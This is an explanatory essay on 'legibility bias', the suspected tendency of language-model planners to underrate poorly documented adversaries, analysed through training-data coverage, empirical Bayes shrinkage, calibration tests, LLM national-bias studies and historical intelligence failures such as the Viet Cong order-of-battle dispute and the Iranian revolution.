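# Legibility bias in how AI agents assess threats and adversaries

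## Legibility, threat assessment and AI planners

Legibility bias is the suspected tendency of AI planners to give too much weight to actors that leave a long written record and too little to those that leave hardly any. An AI planner is a system built on a language model that assesses a situation and proposes or takes a series of actions toward a goal. Suppose a government asks such a system how to keep a port open during a war. One opponent is a navy. Public registers list its ships, and trade magazines print their tonnage and missile ranges. The other opponent is a network of couriers who carry money and orders to a militia that is shelling the docks from the hills above the harbour. Half the villages along the route could name the couriers, but no document mentions them. They may well matter more than the navy, because the militia would have to stop shelling the docks without them. A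 system that learned about the world from text would have very little evidence of this.

So far nobody appears to have measured the bias directly in a planning agent. The suspicion that it exists rests on better-studied facts, starting with how uneven the written record is and how language models learn from it. The relevant difference between the navy and the couriers is documentation, meaning the amount of accessible text about an actor, which is only loosely related to technology. A secret submarine programme is advanced but leaves little public text, while a famous insurgency armed with old rifles can be the subject of many books.

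### Scott's idea of legibility

Legibility here means how easily someone at a distance can identify, count and compare a thing from written or recorded information. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments simplify the people and land they govern until distant officials can count and tax them. In a later essay, printed in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott describes a small road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road of their own. These names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs one name for one road, so the state calls it Route 77. Strangers can use the number, but it doesn't tell them where the road goes, as the local names did.

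The losses can be much larger. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured a forest only by its expected annual timber revenue. They sorted sample trees into five sizes and calculated the rest from those. Their tables left out fodder, thatch, medicinal bark and most of the animals. They then planted woods to match the tables, in straight rows of a single species and age. Yields were excellent for nearly a century. Then the soil that the old forest had built up became depleted, and growth declined steeply.

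Earlier states had the opposite problem, too little legibility. Officials who knew little about the people and wealth under them sometimes demanded too much, which set off flight or revolt, and sometimes failed to call on resources that were there. Poor records therefore do not by themselves push an estimate downward, so the claim that AI planners tend to underweight what is poorly recorded needs its own evidence. People also had reasons to stay illegible. Local elites protected their odd weights and measures to keep officials out, and when France taxed houses by their windows and doors, peasants built houses with fewer of them. The political scientist David Laitin fairly objected that Scott picked confirming cases from the whole of history. Such examples can explain a mechanism, but they cannot establish how often it does harm.

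Much of this also applies to a system trained on text, which, like Scott's distant official, depends on what other people recorded for their own purposes. People who hide from a tax collector or an army tend to stay out of the training data as well. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) draw on Scott for this comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They describe large models, like market prices and government statistics, as "lossy" summaries, which are useful but permanently discard detail. They expect the models to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

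The comparison does not hold for forms and categories. A census records only what fits its fixed categories, while a language model can take in gossip, court testimony or a soldier's rambling diary. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning in general strips away far less information than the old bureaucracies did and picks up some tacit knowledge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes a hypothetical military case in which an agent reads a loosely worded report of vehicles gathering near a tree line at dusk, matches it with odd thermal readings from the night before, and flags a probable threat that no analyst had tagged.

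So absence from text hides an actor from a language model, but informality alone does not. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of what people know has never been written down or even spoken. The states Scott describes went on to impose surnames and straight rows of trees until the world matched their records, which a model cannot do.

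### How a language model acquires knowledge

Developers train a language model on text, much of it from the web, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. They filter the text, split it into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Each time the model makes an error, training slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold a lot of factual information. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its parameters without looking anything up.

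Facts can be lost before a model's training begins. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian search company Yandex, gives a measure of this loss. The main stage of training used 17.5 trillion tokens. Yandex's engineers took a set of factual questions, retrieved web pages that helped to answer them, and checked whether their training data contained those pages. They had never collected 41% of the pages and had collected but later filtered out another 24%, which left 35%. A search engine could find these pages, and they covered subjects that somebody had thought worth a test question, so the figures are not an estimate for militias or couriers. Coverage of obscure actors is probably, if anything, worse. The engineers also found that the legal text in their collection leaned toward criminal and international law, while users more often wanted help with practical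 matters such as administrative law.

How often a fact appears in training data matters, as well as whether it appears at all. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that when a method that had worked in short training runs was applied to a much larger body of text, scores on factual questions failed to rise as expected and sometimes fell. It attributes this to dilution, because each useful fact now made up a smaller share of the training text. Repeating the same text did not solve the problem, but rewriting pages in a variety of wordings helped. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that models encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, which makes the rare ones harder to retrieve. *LMEnt* (2025) adds that models both learn and forget facts throughout training, so a fact mentioned once early on may not be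 retained. Journalists, hobbyists and rival governments restate a navy's strength in thousands of different ways, whereas the couriers may appear in a single local newspaper story, if at all.

Retrieval, which gives a model documents or search results to use when it answers, can fill some of these gaps. In Yandex's comparison, a smaller model with search did far better on short factual questions than a larger model without it, which is a strong reason not to equate what a planner can find with what its parameters hold. But retrieval only works if somebody has written the relevant page and the model issues a query that finds it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* notes that knowledge of a field helps a model write good queries. A planner whose parameters hold nothing about the couriers is unlikely to search for them by name, though a well-chosen search for how the militia gets its supplies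 might still find them.

### From a situation to a plan

Threat assessment means judging which actors could do harm and how likely they are to do it. Analysts commonly break it into capability (what an actor is able to do), intent (what it wants to do) and opportunity (whether it has the access and the right moment to act). A navy's capability is among the most legible things in war, and its opportunities are partly legible because ships need ports and deep water. The couriers' capability consists of trust and a knowledge of back roads, which have no standard unit of measurement. Intent is hard to read in both cases, although states give some evidence of theirs in published doctrine and speeches.

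Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out how an automated planner could go through this work. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, and what they present is a proposed design. The steps, somewhat simplified, run as follows:

1. The system reads the orders from higher command and lists the composition and general strength of the enemy forces it faces.
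2. It estimates what those forces can do and where they are. Where sensors have not found a unit, a model trained on the enemy's doctrine supplies a likely position, such as a command post on high ground or artillery behind a ridge. The map shows these guesses as dashed lines.
3. It generates several courses of action open to the enemy and ranks them by likelihood and by the threat they pose.
4. It plays its own side's options against the most likely enemy course in a simulation and recommends the best one to the commander.

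The result is a list of actors, an estimate for each, and a plan. Other designs, such as *IFPV* (2026), divide the work differently. *IFPV* splits planning among four agents called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator. But any planner has to list the actors, make an estimate for each and form a plan, and a poorly documented actor can be left out at any of these steps.

The model may leave the couriers off the list entirely, which is an error of omission. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, warn that a language model cannot detect by itself whether relevant context is missing, so there is no reason to expect it to write "unknown" where the couriers should be. The dashed lines in the South Korean design are a sensible answer when the enemy is an army with manuals, but a courier network has no manual to train on. The same technique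 would probably fill the map of the hills above the port with more regular units.

Suppose instead that a single police memo mentions the couriers and the planner lists them. It may still underrate how much they matter. For large formations, Park and colleagues propose that the simulation give each unit a combat power index based on its weapons and branch of service. A courier on a motorbike would score close to zero on that scale. A planner that reasons in words has no such formula, and it has a vast number of passages that associate navies with power but only one memo about the couriers. A low estimate can be reasonable when evidence is thin, but it is a mistake if poorly documented actors regularly turn out stronger than well-documented actors with the same estimate.

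The planner can also assess the couriers correctly and then do nothing about them, which is neglect in the plan. For example, it might describe them as the militia's lifeline and rate them above the navy, but still send every patrol to sea. This may happen because most of the worked-out responses in its training text concern ships. The planning procedure may also be at fault. If the system tests its options only against the most likely enemy course of action, and that course is a naval blockade, the simulation will leave out the couriers however highly they are rated.

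A reader who sees only the finished plan cannot tell which of these happened, because the plan puts the patrols at sea in every case. But the failures need different fixes. Better search could correct an omission, but it would not help a planner that already has the memo and discounts it. Early errors also do the most damage. Park and colleagues warn that a poor picture of the enemy leads to manoeuvre plans that miss their objectives. A checking agent at the end of the process can catch the error only if it has another source of information.

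### Wargames and current use

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British defence manual that calls wargames "safe-to-fail environments" for exploring what works. The essay acknowledges that games cannot predict the future, since each one starts from a scenario that somebody wrote. That scenario includes the list of forces, so if the designers leave out couriers, the game cannot show what couriers could have done.

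Umpiring has long been the bottleneck in wargaming. Nineteenth-century Prussian officers found the rulebook of their Kriegsspiel so burdensome that they developed a freer version, in which experienced umpires decided the results, but then complained that nobody knew how to umpire it. The US Army War College has tried using language models to help. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (War Room, 2025) describe a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Faculty fed both teams' written plans to a model, which identified where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. In large battles, the faculty decided who won, and the model then estimated losses for the major units from the order of battle in the exercise handbook. Faculty had to edit out occasional details the model had made up. The arrangement is efficient, but a force missing from the handbook has no entry for the model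 to consult.

Language models have moved quickly into institutions that assess threats. Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that the US government was already using them for scenario planning and to suggest courses of action. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that NATO has a research group on the military uses of these models, and lists intelligence analysis and wargaming among possible applications.

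The most consequential case is probably Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing military data. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets there. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use. By September 2026 it had moved Maven to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and Maven's users were comparing ChatGPT with xAI's Grok. Maven keeps growing. An official quoted by Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

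Everyday use is far wider. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to it, for use by 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Much of that use is presumably office work, and public accounts don't include a figure for the share that involves judging an adversary. It is also unclear how far the platform supports planning agents. One unnamed official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents on it, although a Pentagon task force had been training sailors to do so in July.

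## When giving less weight to an undocumented actor is an error

A planner that rates the couriers far below the navy may be reasoning well, because it has only one police memo about them, and single memos are often wrong. Anyone who calls the low rating an error has to say which feature of the couriers caused it and what rating a good reasoner would give on the same evidence.

### Four properties that come apart

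People who worry about how AI planners assess irregular opponents tend to confuse documentation with three other properties: technology (how advanced an actor's equipment is), formality (its legal status, ranks and fixed membership) and concealment (how hard it tries to stay out of sight). The couriers have almost no documentation, almost no technology and no formal standing, and they hide from the army, so their case alone can't show which property causes a planner's errors.

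Other actors combine the properties differently. Somali pirates around 2010 attacked cargo ships from open skiffs with rifles and ladders, yet newspapers covered them extensively and the International Maritime Bureau published details of reported attacks. The US Air Force's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. Until then, the public had mostly guesswork to read, and a popular model kit sold from 1986 got both the plane's name and its shape wrong. The hacker collective Anonymous had no formal membership and included skilled participants who hid their identities, yet journalists wrote about it often. Conversely, a rural police reserve could have ranks, a payroll and a legally appointed commander, but keep its only records in a paper ledger in one district office.

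| Actor | Documentation | Technology | Formality | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali pirates, around 2010 | High | Low | Low | Partial |
| F-117 aircraft, mid-1980s | Low | High | High | High |
| Anonymous, around 2011 | High | High | Low | High |
| Rural police reserve (imagined) | Low | Low | High | None |

Legibility bias concerns only how well an actor is documented. The pirates are well documented, so a planner that underrated them would have some other reason, which might be their simple equipment, such as ladders. In practice, actors with simple equipment are often poorly documented too, because much of the text about regular armies comes from their budgets, auditors and procurement laws. A finding that a model underrates militias could therefore have several explanations.

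Whether something is documented also depends on what the reader can access. In 1985, an American officer with the right clearance could read a lot about the F-117. An AI planner with access to classified files would likewise have a different set of undocumented actors from one that reads only the open web.

### How much one report is worth

Economists face a similar problem of uneven evidence when they rate hundreds of schools, hospitals or judges. A common solution is empirical Bayes, which Walters (2024) explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*. The researcher makes a rough estimate for each unit, pools the estimates to learn how the population is spread, and then pulls each estimate toward the population mean, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

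Suppose the armed groups in a region have an average military capability of 20 on some index, with a standard deviation of 20. (Very weak groups can score below zero.) Reports on a group's capability are right on average, but the error in each has a standard deviation of 60. One group has 90 independent reports, which average 60. Another has a single report, which also puts it at 60.

Walters gives the formula in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, a set of lecture slides. In words, it is:

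estimate = w × average of the reports + (1 − w) × population mean

w = population variance ÷ (population variance + error variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so the population variance is 400. The error variance of one report is 3,600, and averaging 90 reports divides it by 90, which leaves 40. The weight w is therefore 400/440 for the documented group and 400/4,000 for the obscure one.

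| | Documented group | Obscure group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 90 | 1 |
| Average of the reports | 60 | 60 |
| Weight on the reports | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Estimate | 56 | 24 |
| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 6 | 19 |

The estimates differ by 32 points even though the reports agree. Shrinkage produces this gap, which may look like prejudice, because a single report this rough adds very little to what the assessor already knew about armed groups in general. An assessor who took single reports at face value would typically be off by 60 points. One who ignored them and always answered 20 would typically be off by 20 points, and shrinkage reduces this to 19.

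An analyst can use Walters's method to estimate the population figures even when most of the groups are obscure and the evidence about any single group is nearly useless. Suppose the analyst has one rough report on each of several hundred groups. The errors mostly cancel in the average, which comes out near 20. The variance of the reports comes out near 4,000, and subtracting the 3,600 due to error leaves a variance of about 400 for the groups themselves.

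Shrinkage leads to errors in unusual cases. If an obscure group's true capability is 60, a faultless assessor's estimate will average 24, or 36 points too low. If the true capability is 0, the estimate will average 18, or 18 points too high. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) applies the same arithmetic to employers who use a test that is less reliable for one group of workers than for another. If the two groups are equally able on average, the employers underrate the strong members of the poorly measured group and overrate its weak members, and the errors cancel out.

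### A definition based on calibration

Even a faultless assessor will therefore regularly underestimate some capable groups. Of the 1,000 obscure groups in the example, about 67 have a true capability above 50, but with one report on each, the assessor would rate almost none of them that high. Any of the 67 could later be cited as a warning, whereas people don't write case studies of obscure militias that proved as weak as expected. So a single miss can't show that an assessor is biased, even if it is a famous historical surprise by a poorly documented force.

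Calibration can reveal legibility bias. An assessor is calibrated if the actors it rates at 30 have an average strength of 30. To test a planner for the bias, one can compare the actual strength of well-documented and poorly documented actors that it gave the same estimate. The planner has the bias if the poorly documented actors are stronger on average. The faultless assessor passes this test, because the actors it rates at 24 average 24 whether it had one report on them or ninety.

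Suppose a planner rates documented groups correctly but rates the obscure group in the example at 10. Groups with that evidence average 24, while documented groups rated 10 average 10, so the planner has a legibility bias of 14 points. A planner that rated every group 10 points too low would be badly calibrated but would have no legibility bias, because obscure and documented groups would exceed their ratings by the same amount.

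A test for bias has to compare actors that received the same estimate and check whether the undocumented ones were in fact stronger. A regression of the estimates on true strength and documentation instead compares actors of equal true strength, and it can show a bias where none exists. Among groups with a true capability of 60, the faultless assessor's estimates average 56 for the documented ones and 24 for the obscure ones. The regression would wrongly count this 32-point gap as bias, because it sorts the groups by their true strength, which the assessor did not know. Aigner and Cain make the same point about wages, where equally able workers from two groups can receive unequal pay even when employers treat neither group unfairly on average. A sample with many weak groups would at least reveal the opposite error at the bottom of the scale, where obscure groups are rated higher than equally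 weak documented ones, but samples of serious threats rarely include many weak groups.

This standard compares a planner's picture with reality and does not require equal treatment. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, define bias about countries in the same way, as the gap between a nation's actual characteristics and the model's perception of it. They argue that it would be unrealistic to assume that all countries behave alike. It would also be unrealistic to assume this of armed groups.

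The assessor in the example makes no error only because it uses the correct population mean. Aigner and Cain assume that employers know the true average of each group, reasoning that competition drives out those who don't. Military planners get much less correction, because wars are infrequent and many obscure groups never fight a battle that would reveal their strength. A wrong average can therefore go uncorrected for decades.

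The right average for obscure groups may also differ from the average for all groups. Strong groups attract reporters, so a lack of coverage can itself be a sign of weakness. If obscure groups average 10, with the same spread as before, the single report of 60 supports an estimate of 15 instead of 24. But if only capable organisations can stay hidden, a lack of coverage could instead be a sign of strength. Walters starts from a model in which a unit's true value is unrelated to the noise in its estimate, and later relaxes that assumption. For armed groups the two are probably strongly related, and the direction of the relationship may vary from one war to the next. The calibration test can be run without settling this first, because it depends only on how accurate the estimates turned out to be.

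Repeated reports can create a real bias. The 90 reports in the example were independent. Suppose instead that they were newspaper articles that all drew on three original sources. The evidence would then be worth only three reports, and the correct estimate would be 30, but a planner that counted every article as fresh evidence would still estimate 56. It would greatly overrate groups with that coverage but not obscure groups, which is legibility bias by the definition above. But because repetition makes the planner too sure of whatever the press says, the planner would overrate documented groups only when the coverage made them look strong, and would underrate groups that the press repeatedly described as weak.

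### What a correct average leaves out

Calibrated estimates can still lead to a bad plan. Suppose a militia needs a capability of 50 to close the port. The obscure group's capability is estimated at 24, with an uncertainty of 19, which gives it about an 8.5% chance of exceeding 50. A group with 90 reports and the same estimate has a chance of less than one in 100,000. If a planner passes on only the estimate, the recipient cannot see that the obscure group is much more likely to be able to close the port.

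The difference grows with the number of obscure groups. If there are twenty like this one and their strengths are independent, the chance that none exceeds 50 is 0.915^20, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one does is about 83%. A planner that writes "24, minor" beside each of the twenty names has judged each group correctly but left the port exposed to that combined risk.

The chance that at least one group exceeds 50 depends heavily on whether the groups' strengths are independent. If the same foreign patron arms all twenty, they will tend to be strong or weak together. That chance then falls, in the extreme case to 8.5%, but if one group does exceed 50, several others are likely to as well. The expected number of groups above 50 is 1.7 either way.

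Shortlists make the problem worse. Aigner and Cain describe a model, based on work by R. L. Thorndike, in which employers hire only people whose predicted ability is above a threshold. Workers whom the test measures poorly rarely qualify, even if they are as able as the others, because shrinkage keeps their predictions close to the mean. In the example, 16% of all groups actually have a strength above 40. If a planner briefs its commander only on groups with an estimate above 40, about 15% of the documented groups would make the list, but fewer than 0.1% of the obscure ones would. The commander would see a list of well-known groups and might reasonably conclude that obscure groups are harmless.

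Aigner and Cain also consider an employer who dislikes risk and so pays less to workers whose ability is harder to judge. They doubt that the effect on wages would be large, partly because a big firm can spread its hiring mistakes over many workers. A planner facing threats should adjust in the opposite direction, preparing more when an opponent is harder to judge. The planner also can't spread mistakes as a big firm can, because one strong militia can close a port even if the other nineteen are weak.

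In the example, the sensible response would be to keep a reserve that can move against whichever group turns out to be dangerous, and to spend the intelligence budget where it would reduce uncertainty most. Ten more reports would cut the uncertainty about the obscure group from 19 to about 13, but would cut the uncertainty about the documented group, the navy, only from 6.0 to 5.7. A planner that keeps collecting on the navy because it already has good sources there would learn little.

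### Neighbouring errors

A planner can know nothing about a particular militia and still be well calibrated. It might answer that groups of this kind average about 20 and that 50 would be unusual but possible, which is a perfect answer in the example. A confident 5 would be an error, and a planner that habitually gave such confident, low answers about undocumented groups would have legibility bias.

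The availability heuristic is closer. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines it as judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of the paper's experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

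These listeners had a complete record, since they had heard every name once, and their error arose in how they used their memories. Legibility bias, by contrast, can affect a reasoner with perfect recall if the archive is lopsided and the reasoner doesn't allow for that. Availability could still be one of its causes. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people chose the first, although all five letters in the study are more common in the third position. They knew plenty of words with K in third place, but such words are hard to recall. Similarly, a language model might have read about the couriers in a story about road repairs but fail to use it when asked about war.

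The streetlight effect is a fault in searching. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. An analyst who spends all week counting ships on satellite images because the images are easy to get makes the same error. But if the analyst then reports that the couriers' strength is unknown and could be considerable, the assessment is sound even though the search was poor.

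The McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, is deciding by what one can measure and disregarding the rest. It comes from a preference for numbers, so it can occur even where documentation is abundant. For example, a commander might have 300 pages of prisoner interviews about an enemy army's collapsing morale and a spreadsheet of its tanks, and plan from the spreadsheet alone. The interviews are text that a language model could easily read.

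### Favouritism toward nations

Several studies have found that language models favour some countries over others, but this is not in itself evidence of legibility bias. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models 109 historical events, each with two rival national accounts, and asked which account was correct. On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. Adding an instruction to be unbiased made almost no difference. Both countries have produced enormous amounts of text, so a lack of documentation is a poor explanation for this preference. Salnikov and colleagues do acknowledge that their own materials, taken mainly from Wikipedia, may favour official histories over oral traditions and the records of non-state groups, which would be a legibility problem.

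Which countries the models favour depends on the question. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 diplomatic and military scenarios with interchangeable countries. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Such advice does not necessarily reflect a good opinion of China and Russia, and the scenarios have no correct answers to check it against. Choi and colleagues asked four models to vote on 66 failed UN Security Council draft resolutions as each of the five permanent members, then compared the results with the real voting record. All four models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than those countries had been.

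Another test by Choi and colleagues could make a faultless reasoner look biased. They told the models, falsely, that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had passed, and asked which member had most likely done it. Three of the four models named Russia most often, while GPT-4o-mini more often named the United States. They count this as bias because nobody had voted against these resolutions. But Russia has used its veto more than any other member in recent decades, so someone who accepted the false premise and knew the record would often guess Russia too. The voting test is better evidence because it compares each answer with what the country did.

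Favouritism may also enter a model during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. Legibility bias, if it comes from an uneven written record, should already be present before then. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had gone from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, the shift favoured the maker's home country or region, though chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their test may have missed preferences the models already had before post-training.

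*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described violations of international law to seven models and swapped the aggressor with the victim. All seven treated the two sides less evenly when the countries were real rivals or recent enemies than when they were fictional or on good terms. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 15. Little has been written about the fictional countries, while some of the real rivals are among the most written-about countries in the world, so this kind of unfairness does not require a shortage of text. But each pair contained either two real countries or two fictional ones, so the experiment could not show how a model would weigh a well-documented actor against one it had barely read about.

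## Intelligence failures involving poorly recorded forces

Human analysts misjudged obscure forces long before language models existed, and governments have investigated some of these mistakes in great detail. The inquiries are good tests of the idea of legibility bias because they often establish what an agency had on file, who read it and why nobody acted on it. In several of the best-known cases, thin documentation was not the main problem.

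### Counting the Viet Cong

American officials spent most of 1967 arguing about how many enemies they faced in South Vietnam. The US military command in Saigon, known as MACV, kept the official order of battle, a running count of enemy units and their strength. It covered regular troops, political organisers and irregulars, who included both village guerrillas and part-time militia. Agencies in Washington had largely accepted MACV's count because, as the CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* explains, MACV had more analysts and saw more of the raw intelligence.

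Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, noticed that reported deaths and desertions were so high that a Viet Cong force of the official size should have been struggling to keep fighting. According to the CIA's *Review Who the Hell*, a review of a book about the affair, Adams studied captured documents and concluded that the Viet Cong were two or even three times as numerous as the official charts showed. Most of the disagreement concerned the irregulars.

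| | MACV | CIA analysts | Final estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregulars | 100,000–120,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 70,000–90,000 (guerrillas only) |
| Total | 292,000 | About 500,000 | 208,000 at most |

These figures come from Harold Ford's history for the CIA, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. Adams's estimate was higher still, at 600,000. The totals don't cover quite the same people, since the last one counts only regular troops and guerrillas.

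US estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam at first appear to show legibility bias. George Carver, the CIA director's assistant for Vietnam, told a White House aide in April 1967 that the figures for regular units were fairly reliable but that the figure for irregulars was far too low. The irregulars figure used by MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, went back to a rough guess from early 1962.

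But documents about the irregulars were plentiful. American troops captured large numbers of Viet Cong papers from the second half of 1965, and most of the 83 footnotes in a study that Adams finished in late 1966 cited such papers. Four days before the final estimate appeared, Adams set out his complaints in a CIA memo, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). He wrote that American intelligence had done no research on the size of the irregular forces between early 1962 and September 1966. He said the problem in the case of one organisation, the Assault Youth, was "not a lack of information, but an absence of research".

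Formality explains more here than documentation, technology or concealment. In *Oral History Transcript*, an interview for a presidential library, Adams (1984) recalled that the central question had been whom to count as an enemy at all. Militia members had no full-time unit and could spend most of the week farming. The CIA's Saigon station pointed out that the Viet Cong used such people for work that uniformed soldiers did in the allied armies, so comparisons of numbers were misleading. MACV's officers answered that the militia were hard to categorise and did not matter much anyway. The final estimate, which the CIA (1967) issued on 13 November, left the militia out of the military total because "they are not offensive military forces". In the text, the CIA admitted that the militia were numerous and judged the political organisers' reach and dedication more important than their number.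 But the total appeared in a table near the front, and Ford doubts that caveats deep in the text had much effect on senior readers.

Politics is the main rival explanation, and it is the better one for 1967. MACV had been telling the public that the enemy was wearing out. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran its order-of-battle section, privately agreed with the figure of 500,000 but said the command would not let him go above 300,000. Robert Komer, by then a senior official in Saigon, told Carver that the true figure was "beside the point", because a much larger figure would leak and cause a public disaster. Carver gave in. Politics is a weaker explanation for the years before 1966, when there was no open dispute and hardly anyone was studying the irregulars. Some of that neglect may have come from a bias toward forces that were easier to count, though a shortage of analysts could also have caused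 it.

It is also unclear whether leaving the militia out was a mistake. A later CIA paper notes that a single total would have misled readers unless the text explained how much weaker a self-defence unit was than a regular one. After the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive of early 1968, Carver argued that the enemy's inability to follow it up showed the lower figures had been about right.

MACV's omission of small regular units is harder to defend. The CIA's *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong Main and Local* puts the regular forces at over 160,000 on 31 January 1968, compared with 118,000 in the November 1967 estimate. Northern troops who arrived in between may account for part of the gap. But the CIA's analysts also found that MACV had omitted large numbers of small units, as Adams had warned in his memo. The men in these units were soldiers by MACV's own definition, so a dispute over who counts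 as a soldier cannot explain their omission.

### The Iranian revolution

In 1978 the Shah of Iran had an army of about 400,000, a feared secret police and a large stock of American weapons, all of which Washington knew about in detail. His opponents organised through mosques and bazaars. Preachers spread word of demonstrations, merchants gave money to strikers, and supporters copied the sermons of the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini onto cassettes and shared them. In August the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. According to a later CIA memo, American agencies did not consider until late November that the Shah might fall. Even then they thought a military regime was likely to replace him and a radical religious government less likely. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and Khomeini's followers took power in February.

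Takeyh quotes the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, admitting that his agency had not foreseen that a 78-year-old cleric who had spent 15 years in exile would set off a national revolution. The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out why, and he later published the study in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Some of his findings fit legibility bias. Only a handful of CIA analysts worked on Iran, and they had little contact with the religious opposition, underrated the political force of religion and made little use of Khomeini's sermons. The opposition was informal and poorly documented, at least in the files that Americans read. Its technology was simple, but Jervis did not find that analysts had dismissed it for that reason.

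Jervis also blamed the way analysts reasoned about the Shah. They believed he would crack down if the protests became a real threat. When he did not, they concluded the threat could not be very serious. Hardly anything short of his fall could have proved them wrong. So part of the failure concerned the best-documented person in the country, though even he had hidden his cancer from the Americans.

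Demand for news of the opposition was also low. *Policy Perception and Misperception* describes a November 1978 note in which President Carter complained about the quality of intelligence, implying that policy was not to blame. A House subcommittee disagreed, finding that policymakers were so set in their attitude to the Shah that they had little interest in his opponents, according to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979). One analyst told the subcommittee that "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran".

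The economist Timur Kuran has offered a more general explanation. People who dislike a dictatorship have good reason to hide it, and each decides whether to protest partly by watching how many others do. A small shift can then bring out a huge crowd that even its members didn't expect. If Kuran is right, better files on the bazaar would have helped American analysts see who could organise a revolution, but not predict when one would start.

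### A wargame and a surprise attack

Millennium Challenge 2002, a US wargame that cost about $250 million, pitted a US force, Blue, against an unnamed Gulf state, Red, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper. Among other ideas, it tested the "operational net assessment", a large shared database that described the opponent as a set of connected political, military and economic systems. Blue expected to destroy Red's hard-to-intercept communications and listen to the rest. Van Riper instead sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft. He then attacked first with a salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

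The organisers refloated the fleet and restarted the game. They also restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stepped down as its commander in protest. The organisers argued that the game was an experiment with several parts, and that thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, argued that bringing the dead back to life on the first day allowed nearly two more weeks of useful trials. This is a fair reason for restarting, but not for restricting Red afterwards. As Micah Zenko recounts in *Red Team* (2015), the command conceded in its own report that these limits had in the end scripted the outcome.

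The game is weak evidence for legibility bias. Red's advantage came from simple technology and concealment, and Blue knew that Red existed and roughly what weapons it had. The missiles were not especially low-tech, and they probably contributed more to the damage than the motorcycles did. The game was also a single run of a simulation, so nobody knows how a real attack at sea would have gone.

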